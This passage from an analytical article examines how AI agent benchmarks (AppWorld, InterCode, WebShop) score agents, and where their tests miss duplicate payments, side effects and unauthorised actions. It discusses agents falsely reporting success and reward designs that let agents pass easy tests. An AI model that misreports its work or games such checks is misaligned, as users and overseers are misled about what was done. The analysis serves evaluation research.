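The last result is a mistake, since Cal now has two requests for $20 and might pay both. It happens because the fourth test puts the new requests in a Python dictionary, which holds only one entry per person:

```
new requests:  Ana 20, Ben 25, Cal 20, Cal 20
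dictionary:    {Ana: 20, Ben: 25, Cal: 20}
expected:      {Ana: 20, Ben: 25, Cal: 20}
```

The test merges the two requests to Cal into one, and no other test counts the requests. In an ordinary dictionary, a later entry also replaces an earlier one with the same key, so an agent that asked Cal for $200 and then for $20 might pass too. Abrich did not try this.

### How reliable are the tests?

Abrich found this error by editing correct solutions and checking whether the tests detected the edits. The audit covered 48 tasks that require the agent to change something, drawn from 16 scenarios in AppWorld's training and development sets.

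| Edit to the correct solution | Episodes | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report success without changing anything | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Leave out the last change | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Make only the first of several similar changes | 39 | 39 | 0 |
| Write one wrong value | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Repeat the last change | 48 | 9 | 39 |

The tests caught every omission and wrong value. They also rejected the correct solution to a nearly identical task, such as one with a different amount or recipient, in all 43 episodes where Abrich graded one. This is good evidence that an agent can't easily pass these tasks without completing them.

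Most of the 39 passes in the last row are probably harmless. In 33 of them, the repeated call wrote nothing more to the database, as when an agent likes a song it has already liked. The other six are real errors. Three are the variants of the work-dinner task, and three are variants of a task in which the agent adds the same song to a Spotify queue twice.

In three other scenarios, the tests caught a harmful repeat: a second text message, a second Venmo payment and a second compressed copy of a folder. AppWorld's guide for people who write new tasks recommends counting the added records, so the missing count in the two faulty scenarios seems to be an oversight. When Abrich added a count to copies of those scenarios' tests, the revised tests rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the six correct solutions.

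Abrich also ran the corrected tests on 13 earlier agent episodes that had passed the originals, and all 13 still passed. In one of them, however, neither version of the tests detected that the agent had started playing music when the user only wanted songs in the queue.

The audit does not show how common such gaps are. Abrich did not choose the scenarios at random, took none from the test sets, and tried only one kind of unrequested change in AppWorld. Abrich runs a company that develops tools for checking automated actions and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the code and most of the evidence are public.

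#### Do agents make this mistake?

AppWorld's developers released 8,190 episodes from the agents they tested in 2024, all on the two test sets. Abrich found that agents created payment requests in 249 of these episodes and repeated an identical call in 29. In six of the 29, the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 episodes failed, nine of them at least partly because a test required exactly one new request. The repeated calls therefore did not raise any of the 2024 scores.

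Abrich cites another audit, in which Gao and Zhou compared 300 AppWorld episodes with the evidence recorded for them and found nothing that contradicted any of the 220 successes. But they did not look for changes outside the task, so they could not have found the duplicates.

#### Corrections to the dataset

Abrich reported the two faulty scenarios to AppWorld's developers in August 2026. Anyone who uses the audited version, 0.1.3.post1, has to add the counts themselves. Abrich could not publish the corrected tests because AppWorld's tests are encrypted and its developers require any copies to be encrypted too.

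The training set also has fewer tasks than the 105 listed earlier. Abrich, and Pu and colleagues, both report 90, and *ProST* could load only 90 training tasks and 57 of the 60 development tasks. None of them explains why tasks are missing. The test sets still have 168 and 417 tasks, so this does not affect test scores.

### Task goal completion and scenario goal completion

AppWorld has two main metrics. Task goal completion (TGC) is the share of tasks whose final state passes every test. Scenario goal completion (SGC) is the share of scenarios in which all three tasks pass.

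The variants in a scenario ask for the same kind of work with different details, so SGC measures consistency. For example, an agent that reads only the first page of a user's songs can find the most-liked one if it is on that page, but this is less likely to be the case in all three variants.

Two agents can have the same TGC but different SGCs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will complete all three tasks in about 73% of scenarios (0.9³). Another agent that completes every task in 90% of scenarios and none in the rest has an SGC of 90%. The second agent is easier to rely on, because its user can learn which jobs not to give it.

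The same calculation shows whether a real agent's failures are concentrated in a few scenarios. Pu and colleagues' agent had a TGC of 86.9% on the normal test set. If it had failed each task independently and with the same probability, its SGC would have been 0.869³, or about 66%, but the reported SGC is 80.4%. The agent failed 22 tasks in only 11 of the 56 scenarios, while independent failures would have affected about 19 scenarios.

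GPT-4o's best results from 2024 come from two pages of a Princeton University leaderboard, *AppWorld Normal* and *AppWorld Challenge*. They show the same pattern:

| Agent and test set | TGC | SGC if failures were independent | Reported SGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, normal | 86.9% | 65.6% | 80.4% |
| Pu and colleagues, challenge | 67.6% | 30.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o, normal | 48.8% | 11.6% | 32.1% |
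| GPT-4o, challenge | 30.2% | 2.8% | 13.0% |

An agent that can't work out how an app behaves will probably fail all three variants, which would explain the clustering. A faulty test that rejected correct work in every variant could also cause it, so clustered failures don't necessarily reflect the agent's weaknesses.

GPT-4o was still far from consistent. On the challenge set, it completed 126 of 417 tasks, but all three variants in only 18 of 139 scenarios. So 72 of its 126 successes came from scenarios in which it failed at least one variant.

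SGC can also reverse a ranking based on tasks completed. Two other GPT-4o agents on the normal set completed 75 and 57 tasks, but the first solved all three variants in 13 scenarios and the second in 15. The difference of two scenarios is small, however, and each agent ran only once.

An agent might fail one variant and pass another because the failed variant is harder, or because the agent made a random mistake that it would not repeat. Researchers would have to run the same tasks several times to find out which explanation is right.

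SGC does not protect against errors in the tests, either. The duplicate payment request passes the tests in all three variants of the work-dinner task, so an agent that always sent it could be scored as completing the whole scenario.

### What partial credit hides

TGC counts a task as done only if all its tests pass. *Position* also reports the average share of tests passed, for 50 tasks from the normal test set. With 50 tasks, each one changes TGC by two percentage points, so small differences in TGC mean little.

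| Model | TGC | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 79.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 51.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with an optimised prompt | 30% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with a memory of past solutions | 52% | 87.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 passed an average of almost 80% of each task's tests but completed fewer than half of the tasks. It passed about 65% of the tests on the 29 tasks it failed. Gemini 3 Flash passed more tests with a memory of past solutions than without one, but completed two fewer tasks.

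The share of tests passed is high partly because some tests check that the agent did not take unwanted actions. In the work-dinner task, an agent that reports success without sending any requests would probably pass at least two of the four tests and score 50% or more, because it left existing requests unchanged and did not give an unwanted answer.

The tests also count equally, however serious the failure. In the earlier table, asking Ben for $52 and deleting an old request each fail one test, so both score 75%, but only the first mistake might cost Ben money. The same failure would also lower the score less in a task with more tests.

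*Position* gives an example of a near miss. The user wanted to reply to Christopher with film recommendations from a note in SimpleNote. One agent found the note, sent a message and finished after 29 steps with a score of 0.88. The score doesn't show whether the message was wrong or the agent made a minor extra change.

#### Partial credit as a reward

Partial credit is more useful in training, because an agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* attempts includes both successes and failures is:

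```
1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

If an agent succeeds at a hard task 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is only 34%. With partial credit, some failed attempts score higher than others, so the agent can learn even when none succeeds. LOOP, an earlier method for training agents on AppWorld, used the share of tests passed as its reward.

The risk of partial credit is that the agent learns to pass the easy tests. Pu and colleagues rewarded only complete success and made 32 attempts per task, which raises the chance of a mixed group, with both successes and failures, to 81%. When they retrained the agent with partial credit, its TGC was 1.8 points lower. They trained only one agent each way, so the difference could be due to chance. With 32 attempts per task, the choice of reward may not matter much.

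Neither reward discourages duplicate requests in the work-dinner task, which is in the training set. Abrich points out that three published training methods, including Pu and colleagues', would give a solution that sends duplicates the same full reward as the correct one. Training would not teach an agent to send duplicates, but it also would not correct an agent that already did.

### What the final state doesn't show

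Even perfect tests of the final state would miss some things a user cares about. For example, an agent might text the wrong person and then delete the message. If the deletion removes the record, the databases would match the expected final state, but the person may already have read the message.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that graders should therefore check whether the user authorised every step that changes something. It defines collateral damage as changes outside what the user authorised, so a later correction would not excuse the deleted text message. AppWorld already records some of the information needed for this check. For each table, it keeps a counter that goes up whenever a call adds, changes or removes a row. Abrich used these counters to find the duplicates. A grader could use them to detect that an agent had written something and then removed it, but not to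 determine whether the user would have objected.

Reading leaves even less trace. If the user asks for the date of a dinner, one agent could search the inbox for a single email while another reads every message. Both change nothing and give the same answer, so both pass. A real user might reasonably object to the second approach, especially if the agent's developer stores what the agent reads.

The final state also doesn't show how much work an agent wasted, as long as the agent finishes within its limits. In the example with Christopher, another agent completed the task in eight steps. The first agent took 29 steps and would have received the same result if it had passed the remaining test.

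AppWorld's checks can also miss that an agent acted without permission. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to ask before buying something if the price has gone up. If the user would have agreed, the purchase is the same whether or not the agent asked. Their extension of AppWorld therefore also checks whether the agent asked the necessary questions.

#### The agent's own report

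AppWorld agents can report success or failure when they finish. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares these reports with the test results for the 8,190 episodes from 2024. If the tests failed, it calls the episode a "false success" when the agent reported success and an "honest failure" when the agent reported failure. In 3,120 episodes, or 38%, the agent stopped without reporting anything.

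TGC counts a task as failed whether the agent admits the failure or wrongly reports success, but the two are very different for a user. A user who is told that a payment failed can make it themselves, but if the agent wrongly says it went through, they may not find out until the recipient complains.

A test can also require a wrong answer even when the databases are right. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task from τ²-Bench, another benchmark for tool-using agents, in which a user cancels two flights and asks what the remaining ones cost. They cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly gave the total as $708, but it failed because the test required the answer to contain "1628". AppWorld's answer checks could go wrong in the same way.

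### Side effects in the other benchmarks

To catch side effects, InterCode's Bash grader instead compares all the file changes that git can detect with those made by the gold command, so nobody has to predict what an agent might do wrong. If an agent appends a line to a file twice, the file's contents no longer match and the episode fails. AppWorld's test for the work-dinner task misses the equivalent mistake.

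However, InterCode's Bash grader also penalises harmless changes, such as a leftover temporary file. AppWorld's test writers can decide which changes are acceptable for each task, but they have to anticipate the unacceptable ones.

| Environment | Unrequested changes that can cause a failure | What the grader misses |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Those that the task's tests cover | Changes that the test writers did not anticipate |
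| InterCode (Bash) | Files added, changed or deleted | Most permissions, empty folders and background programs |
| InterCode (SQL) | None directly | Any change to the data that doesn't alter the agent's latest output |
| InterCode (Python) | None | Anything outside the submitted function |
| WebShop | None | Little, since the agent can only browse and buy one product |

WebShop doesn't grade side effects, but this is a minor weakness because its agents can hardly cause any. Buying the wrong product means failing the task itself. The omission matters more in InterCode's SQL tasks, where an agent can delete records and still get full marks for its answer.

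Abrich suggests replacing AppWorld's separate checks for unwanted changes with a comparison of the whole final state, much as InterCode does for files. This would catch the duplicate payment request and the music that the user didn't ask for. But the comparison would have to ignore details that vary between correct solutions, such as the time of a payment. Some tasks also have several correct final states. If the user asks the agent to text a friend about dinner, many different messages would do, so someone would still have to decide which parts to check.

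## How much of a score comes from interaction?

An SQL agent that succeeds on its sixth turn may have read an error message and corrected its query. Or it may have spent five turns looking up table names, or guessed until its sixth query was right. The success rate counts these episodes equally. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare agents that differ in only one respect, but most published comparisons change several things at once.

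### InterCode: one turn against ten

In 2023, Yang and colleagues ran each model on InterCode in two settings. In the single-turn setting, the grader scored the model's first command. In the "Try Again" setting, the model had up to ten turns and saw the output of each command before writing the next. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | SQL, one turn | SQL, up to ten turns | Bash, one turn | Bash, up to ten turns |
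|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 73.7% | 34.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.5% | 47.3% | 34.5% | 46.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 7.4% | 15.6% | 24.6% | 38.7% |
| text-bison-001 | 11.5% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 22.5% |

GPT-4 gained 64.6 points on SQL, more than any other model. But the one-turn SQL test is a poor measure of SQL skill, because the agent has to guess the table and column names. GPT-4 did slightly worse on this test than GPT-3.5, and Google's text-bison-001 did better than both. Bash tasks require less guessing, so most models did much better on them in one turn.

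#### What the schema explains

To find out how much the missing names mattered, Yang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a setup to measure its effect. They added the full database schema to the prompt in both settings and tested three of the models again:

| Model | Schema in the prompt | One turn | Up to ten turns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 10.5% | 47.3% | 36.8 |
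| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 67.9% | 72.8% | 4.9 |
| text-bison-001 | No | 11.5% | 12.9% | 1.4 |
| text-bison-001 | Yes | 61.4% | 63.9% | 2.5 |
| chat-bison-001 | No | 7.9% | 9.9% | 2.0 |
| chat-bison-001 | Yes | 49.2% | 54.9% | 5.7 |

Within each row, the agent starts with the same information, so the gain comes from the extra turns. A model's two rows differ only in whether it was given the schema. With one turn, the schema raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 57.4 points. Nine more turns added 36.8 points without the schema but only 4.9 with it. Most of the 36.8-point gain therefore came from information that the one-turn agent lacked, not from correcting faulty SQL.

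Even the 4.9 points don't measure correction alone, because a schema lists a table's columns but not its records. If a question asks about American airlines, the agent may still have to check whether the database stores the country as "USA" or "United States". The extra turns helped more on questions labeled hard in Spider (8.0 points) than on easy ones (2.0 points). Yang and colleagues write that models with the schema still "benefit greatly" from interaction, which seems too strong for gains of 2.5 to 5.7 points.

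The ten-turn score is still informative, because looking up table and column names is also a way of using feedback, and the models differed more at this than at writing SQL. GPT-3.5 led text-bison-001 by only 6.5 points when they had the schema and one turn, but by 34.4 points when they had ten turns and no schema. Text-bison-001 could evidently write many of the queries but rarely found the names it needed, although a few short commands would have listed them. InterCode's SQL score is therefore good evidence that a model can explore an unfamiliar database, but weaker evidence that it can repair a query.

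Yang and colleagues did not include GPT-4 in the ablation, so we can't divide its 64.6-point gain in the same way. In ten turns without the schema, GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-3.5 did with the schema, so it must usually have found the right tables. If GPT-4 could also match GPT-3.5's one-turn score when given the schema, most of its gain came from finding the names in the schema.

### Who decides when the agent is done?

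A "Try Again" episode ends as soon as a command earns a reward of 1, so the agent never has to recognise a correct answer. The agent also receives its reward after every command and is told in the prompt that a higher reward means a closer answer. If the reward rises from 0.4 to 0.75 when the agent adds a condition to its query, the condition was probably right.

The automatic stop can raise the success rate even if the agent ignores all feedback. Suppose each guess has an independent 10% chance of being right. The chance that at least one of ten guesses is right is:

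```
1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65
```

This agent would score 10% with one turn and 65% with ten, without learning anything between turns. Real guesses aren't independent, since a model that invents a table name once may well invent it again. But some of the gain from ten turns could still come from having more attempts.

With ReAct, by contrast, the agent decides when to submit. Yang and colleagues compared the two settings using GPT-3.5. They also tested Plan & Solve, in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out.

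| Setting | What ends the episode | SQL success | SQL turns, average | Bash success | Bash turns, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn | The first command | 10.5% | 1 | 34.5% | 1 |
| Try Again | A reward of 1, or the turn limit | 47.3% | 7.25 | 46.5% | 6.15 |
| ReAct | The agent, or the turn limit | 58.7% | 5.30 | 20.5% | 4.40 |
| Plan & Solve | The agent | 49.1% | 4.29 | 28.0% | 6.65 |

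On Bash, GPT-3.5 succeeded less than half as often with ReAct as with "Try Again", and less often than in a single turn. The ReAct episodes averaged 4.4 turns. If every failed episode had reached the ten-turn limit, the average would have been about 8 or more, so the agent must often have submitted a wrong result before then. In some of these episodes, an extra command may have replaced the right output.

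The stopping rule can't be the whole explanation, because ReAct did better than "Try Again" on SQL. The prompts differ too. The ReAct prompt doesn't show the reward, asks the model to reason before each action, and includes worked examples. One example, the earlier question about high schoolers, shows the model looking up the names, which GPT-3.5 tended not to do. With ReAct, the share of GPT-3.5's SQL commands that failed to run fell from 46.4% to 6.9%. The better prompt may have outweighed the harder stopping rule on SQL but not on Bash. The experiment can't confirm this because it changed the prompt and the stopping rule together.

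A different prompt can also change which tasks a model solves. On Bash, GPT-3.5 solved 41 tasks with ReAct and 56 with Plan & Solve, but only 21 tasks were in both groups.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the automatic stop to Plan & Solve. After carrying out its plan, the model had up to three more turns, and the episode ended if the reward reached 1. It succeeded on 45.5% of 44 SQL tasks, compared with 49.1% for ordinary Plan & Solve on the full set. This suggests the automatic stop and a few extra turns don't help much by themselves, but with only 44 tasks, the margin of error is about 15 points either way.

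People who know SQL seem to find it easier to decide when to submit. Yang and colleagues made that decision themselves on 15 of the tasks and solved 13.

### WebShop: higher scores from shorter episodes

WebShop has no one-turn setting, because an agent has to search, open a product and buy it. The closest equivalent is the rule baseline, which uses no feedback and has a Task Score of 45.6 and a success rate of 9.6%.

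An agent can evidently get a moderate score on WebShop without remembering anything. Yao and colleagues' imitation agent chose each click from the current page alone, so it couldn't compare a product with one it had already seen, yet it had a success rate of 29.1% and a Task Score of 59.9. When the researchers added one earlier page and the last five actions to its input, its Task Score fell to 57.3. The small language models of 2022 may have handled the longer input badly, and a current model might do better with it.

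Reinforcement learning made the agent explore even less. Its average episode fell from 9.4 steps to 4.8, and its longest took five, whereas expert shoppers averaged 11.3. Its Task Score still rose by 2.5 points, although it selected fewer of the right options. A higher Task Score therefore doesn't mean that an agent has become better at exploring.

Partial credit makes early purchases attractive, and the training method may have added to this. It used a discount factor, γ, which multiplies the reward once for each step the agent has to wait for it. If γ is 0.9, for example, a reward of 0.75 after four steps is worth more than a perfect purchase after nine:

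```
0.75 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.49
1.00 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39
```

An agent trained this way has a reason to buy a roughly suitable product instead of looking for a better one. Yao and colleagues suggest adding a bonus for exploration during training.

The experts' longer episodes don't prove that exploring made them more successful, either, because their biggest advantage over the agents was in selecting options, which usually takes one click per option once the right product is open. Researchers could test directly whether exploring helps by limiting experts to five steps, or by requiring an agent to open several products before it buys one.

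### AppWorld: twice as many turns

Pu and colleagues tested their trained AppWorld agent with a budget of 50 turns, as in training, and then with 100. They also tested the model it was based on, before any training on AppWorld. The table shows average task goal completion over four runs. The last column gives the gain as a share of the tasks the agent failed with 50 turns.

| Agent and test set | 50 turns | 100 turns | Gain | Gain as a share of failures |
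|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, normal | 79.5% | 83.2% | 3.7 | 18% |
| Trained, challenge | 54.6% | 66.1% | 11.5 | 25% |
| Untrained, normal | 22.8% | 32.4% | 9.6 | 12% |

The trained agent gained most on the hardest tasks and on apps that were not in its training tasks, probably because learning a new app takes turns. The untrained model gained more points on the normal set, but it had far more failures to recover from. Even with 100 turns, it was 47 points behind the trained agent with 50 turns, so most of the trained agent's score came from its training.

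Besides changing the turn budget, Pu and colleagues raised the limit on text from about 32,000 tokens to 61,000 and lowered the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, from 0.9 to 0.6. A lower temperature might prevent some careless errors even without extra turns.

The turn limit was probably a tighter constraint than the text limit. During training, episodes averaged 42.5 of the 50 allowed turns, and only 0.18% reached the text limit. But the test tasks may need more text, and Pu and colleagues report no run that changes only the number of turns.

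#### Longer episodes or more attempts?

Pu and colleagues also report how often at least one of four attempts succeeded, which helps to separate the benefit of continuing from the benefit of trying again:

| Test set | One attempt, 100 turns | At least one success in four attempts, 50 turns each |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.2% | 89.2% |
| Challenge | 66.1% | 67.7% |

On the challenge set, one long attempt did almost as well as four short ones, although the short attempts had twice as many turns in total. This is consistent with the agent building on what it learns about an unfamiliar app during an attempt and losing that knowledge when it starts a new one. Starting again helped more on the normal set, so more of the failures there may have been chance errors. The changes in temperature and text limit also affect this comparison.

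### Do extra turns always help?

Pu and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work that, they say, found little benefit from more turns for untrained general agents. That work, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026), tested models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Accuracy usually rose at first as episodes got longer, then levelled off or fell. For some models, it was unstable or fell from the start.

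The two experiments are hard to compare. Li and colleagues did not use AppWorld, and they measured episode length in tokens. More importantly, when an agent tried to finish, their program prompted it to continue until it had used its whole budget. Pu and colleagues only raised a limit, so their agent could still stop before reaching it.

If an AppWorld agent completes a payment in 20 turns, raising its limit from 50 to 100 turns changes nothing, but forcing it to continue could lead it to pay again. Li and colleagues found that agents often lost correct answers in this way as their episodes got longer. But some of the changes were probably due to chance, because the agents made a new attempt for each budget.

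Pu and colleagues' own untrained model also gained 9.6 points from a larger budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* gives further evidence against a general limit. Across several benchmarks, newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

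AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when agents can check their own work. If so, it should help AppWorld agents more than WebShop agents. An AppWorld agent can, for example, query Venmo to see whether a payment went through, but a WebShop agent gets no feedback from the shop on whether a product meets the request. AISI also recommends reporting results as a curve over different amounts of computation, because performance may still be rising at the point where a single score is measured.

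#### Running out of turns

An agent that scores low under a small step limit may still have more to try. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) varied the limit for a web-search agent from 50 to 300 steps. As the limit rose, the typical length of successful episodes hardly changed, while failed episodes grew longer. Many failures therefore came from running out of steps rather than from giving a wrong answer early. Researchers could make the same comparison in AppWorld by reporting the lengths of successful and failed episodes separately.

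The agent may also spend its turns badly. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, gave AppWorld agents a budget of steps, API calls or tokens. At every turn, the agent saw its total and remaining budget:

```
remaining budget = previous budget − cost of the last action
```

Two small untrained models struggled to finish within their budgets even with this information. Training that penalised overspending improved them more than training that rewarded only task success. The trained agents also adjusted to budgets they had not seen. A score under a tight limit therefore partly measures how well an agent manages its budget.

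It also matters whether the budget counts steps or API calls. An agent that looks up 600 songs in one block of code uses one step but at least 600 API calls, so the same code would do well under a step budget and badly under a call budget.

### Controls that would isolate the use of feedback

A fair test would rule out the other explanations for a higher score one at a time:

| Other explanation | Control |
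|---|---|
| The agent received facts it didn't have before | Give every agent the same facts at the start, such as the schema |
| It had more attempts | Allow the same number of turns, but replace each output with a fixed message such as "try again" |
| The environment stopped it at the right moment | Hide the reward and let the agent decide when to submit |
| It had a better prompt | Use the same instructions and worked examples |
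| It had more text or less randomness | Keep the text limit and temperature fixed when changing the number of turns |
| Some tasks were impossible in fewer turns | Work out how many tasks are solvable at each limit |

On InterCode's SQL tasks, researchers could give GPT-3.5 the schema and the ReAct prompt, hide the reward, and compare ten turns of real output with ten turns of "try again". Any difference would come from what the model learned from the database. They could then replace the real output with only "the query ran" or "the query failed". This would show whether the model uses the details of an error message or only the fact that the query failed.

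A more direct test is to give two agents the same mistake and see which recovers. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) runs this test on models before and after reinforcement learning. On four benchmarks, including InterCode's SQL tasks, the trained models' advantage shrank when the turn limit was tight, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

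To find out why, Zhu and colleagues placed both models in identical situations and compared their next actions. They used FrozenLake, a simple grid game, and DeepCoder-MT, a programming benchmark, because they could score individual steps reliably there. They then inserted a wrong action just before the model's turn and repeated the comparison:

| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
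| Situations where the trained model's next action was better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after an inserted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after an inserted error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Success after an inserted error, original model | 38.6% | 22.9% |

The trained model chose better actions than the original model after errors, but in ordinary situations its next action was no better on average. This is good evidence that training had improved its use of feedback. Success rates alone could not have shown this, because a model that rarely makes mistakes can score as well as one that makes many and corrects them.

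The last two rows of the table need only a final grade, so researchers could run the same test on all three benchmarks. In InterCode, they could start each agent after the same failed query. In WebShop, they could fix the seed and replay the clicks that led to an unsuitable product. In AppWorld, they could run the same faulty code from a task's starting state, choosing errors the agent can still correct. A failed login caused by a wrong user ID would be suitable, but a payment to the wrong person would not, because the agent would fail the task however well it responded.

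## When can two scores on the same benchmark be compared?

In papers from 2026, success rates on WebShop range from 5% to 82%. Part of this range reflects how good the agents are, and the rest comes from differences in the shop, the requests, the program around the model and the way researchers counted successes. Scores on AppWorld and InterCode vary for similar reasons.

### Three versions of WebShop

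The original WebShop by Yao and colleagues has almost 1.2 million products, but many researchers now run a smaller version, which needs less memory and starts faster. Liao and Liang used the first 100,000 products and 1,021 human-written requests for those products. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used only 1,000 products, with computer-generated requests.

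| Products | Requests | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,181,436 | Written by people | Human experts 59.6%, imitation agent 29.1% (2022) |
| 100,000 | Written by people | Qwen2.5-7B 28%, Llama-3.1-8B 14%, neither trained on WebShop |
| 1,000 | Computer-generated | Qwen2.5-1.5B 79.7%, after training on WebShop |

The agent in the last row has only 1.5 billion parameters, yet its success rate is 20 points above the human experts'. This doesn't necessarily mean it is better at shopping, because it probably took an easier test and had been trained for it.

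Each WebShop query returns up to 50 products, which is 5% of the products in the smallest shop and 0.004% of those in the original. If a shop stocks only a few waterproof sneakers, even a poorly worded query will probably find the right pair. The small shop also has fewer substitutes for the target product, but an agent that finds the target doesn't need one.

The requests probably raise scores too. A program has to build them from the product data, so their wording is likely to match the labels that the scorer checks. People use synonyms, which the original scorer often missed, and this lowered the experts' score by about eight points.

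The agent also had far more practice than the experts, who had qualified with five trial tasks. Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained the agent in 150 rounds, each with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, for a total of 19,200 episodes, or about 19 for every product in the shop. They kept 500 requests for testing, but the shop had the same products in training and testing. For a fair comparison, researchers could run the trained agent in the original shop on the experts' 500 requests, or ask people to shop in the small one.

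### The same baseline with different scores

Papers on training methods usually report how much a new method improves on an older one. A common baseline is GRPO, which trains an agent by comparing its attempts at the same task. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, and Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, both use it, as do Chen, Zhou and colleagues. All three papers report WebShop results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

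| Paper | GRPO | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhou and colleagues | 71.4% | 79.7% | 8.3 |
| Ren and colleagues | 71.1% | 81.5% | 10.4 |
| Tang and colleagues | 56.8% | 75.1% | 18.3 |

Tang and colleagues report the largest gain but the lowest final score. Their gain would have been about four points against a baseline of 71%. Their agent also learned from annotated examples before the main training, which may account for part of the improvement. GRPO's results varied by less than four points between training runs, so the 14-point gap between the baselines is too large to be chance, and the settings or the software must have differed.

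The top two methods, however, are too close to rank. Their percentages are consistent with three runs of 128 test episodes each, so 79.69% would be 306 successes out of 384 and 81.51% would be 313. A difference of seven episodes could easily be chance.

Some baselines probably match because the papers copied a single measurement of each model. All three papers give GPT-4o a success rate of 23.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.9%, as does *T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), another paper on training. Chen, Zhou and colleagues explain that they took their baselines from earlier publications. *T²PO* also describes WebShop as having 1.1 million products, while Chen, Zhou and colleagues used 1,000, so the copied scores cannot be the right comparison for both versions.

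### Specialists and general models

In *T²PO*, an agent based on Qwen3-8B succeeded on 82.4% of WebShop tasks after training, while Claude Sonnet 4, which received only instructions, succeeded on 39.8%. Most of Qwen3-8B's score must come from practice on WebShop, because Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, succeeded on only 5.9% without training. The higher score therefore doesn't show that Qwen3-8B is more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.

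The result is still useful to someone who needs an agent for one narrow job and can afford to train it. It is much less useful for choosing a general assistant, because Claude Sonnet 4 had no such training and might also have improved with it.

The same paper shows why a comparison must use the same metric. An agent that had learned only from examples scored 70.9 on Task Score, and one trained with an older form of reinforcement learning scored 70.3. But their success rates were 26.6% and 61.9%, respectively.

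### The program around the model

Even without further training, the same model can get very different scores depending on its harness, the program that supplies its prompt, tools, memory and limits. Liao and Liang therefore define the agent they test to include the model, the prompt, the record of earlier steps, the settings for randomness and the rules for invalid actions. In their WebShop experiment, the prompt listed every available action, and the harness asked again, up to twice, if the model chose an action that wasn't listed. These extra requests didn't count as steps.

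With this harness, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 28% of tasks in the 100,000-product shop. Ren and colleagues list the same model, also untrained, at 7.8% with a plain prompt, 19.5% with ReAct and 28.8% with Reflexion, in which the model reviews a failed attempt before trying again. The tests may also have used different shops and step limits, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the harness alone. But they show that naming the model and the benchmark doesn't fully describe a test.

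*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, changes the harness deliberately and leaves the model alone. Claude Opus 4.6 reads records of an agent's episodes, then edits its prompts, tools and control code. After up to 15 rounds of edits, the WebShop results were:

| Model | Original harness | Best edited harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% | 49% |

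These rates count a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of two attempts, so they are not single-attempt success rates. If the attempts were independent, as in the earlier example of repeated guesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores of 60% and 76% would correspond to single-attempt rates of about 37% and 51%. The true single-attempt rates are probably higher, because some tasks are harder than others.

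The two-attempt rule applies to both columns, so it doesn't explain the gains, but choosing the best round might explain some of them. If an unchanged agent had a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its best result in 15 rounds would average about 68%. The edits also used evidence from the same 100 tasks used for scoring, so some may work only on those tasks. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, GPT-5.4 reached 73.8% in its best round but had fallen to 49.5% by the last. A harness intended for use should therefore have a score on new tasks, from a round chosen beforehand.

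### AppWorld: the leaderboard and the models outside it

In February 2026, Pu and colleagues' trained agent, based on Qwen3-14B, led the AppWorld leaderboard with 86.9% on the normal test set and 67.6% on the challenge set. But a leaderboard ranks only submitted results. In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with a simple ReAct agent and no training. GPT-5.4 completed 82.1% of the normal tasks, 4.8 points below the leader, and 81.1% of the challenge tasks, 13.5 points above it.

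They then added a skill library, a set of written rules and procedures that a model draws from its earlier episodes. These are their figures for task goal completion (TGC):

| Model | Normal, plain | Normal, with skills | Challenge, plain | Challenge, with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 88.7% | 81.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 89.3% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 81.0% | 49.4% | 54.9% |
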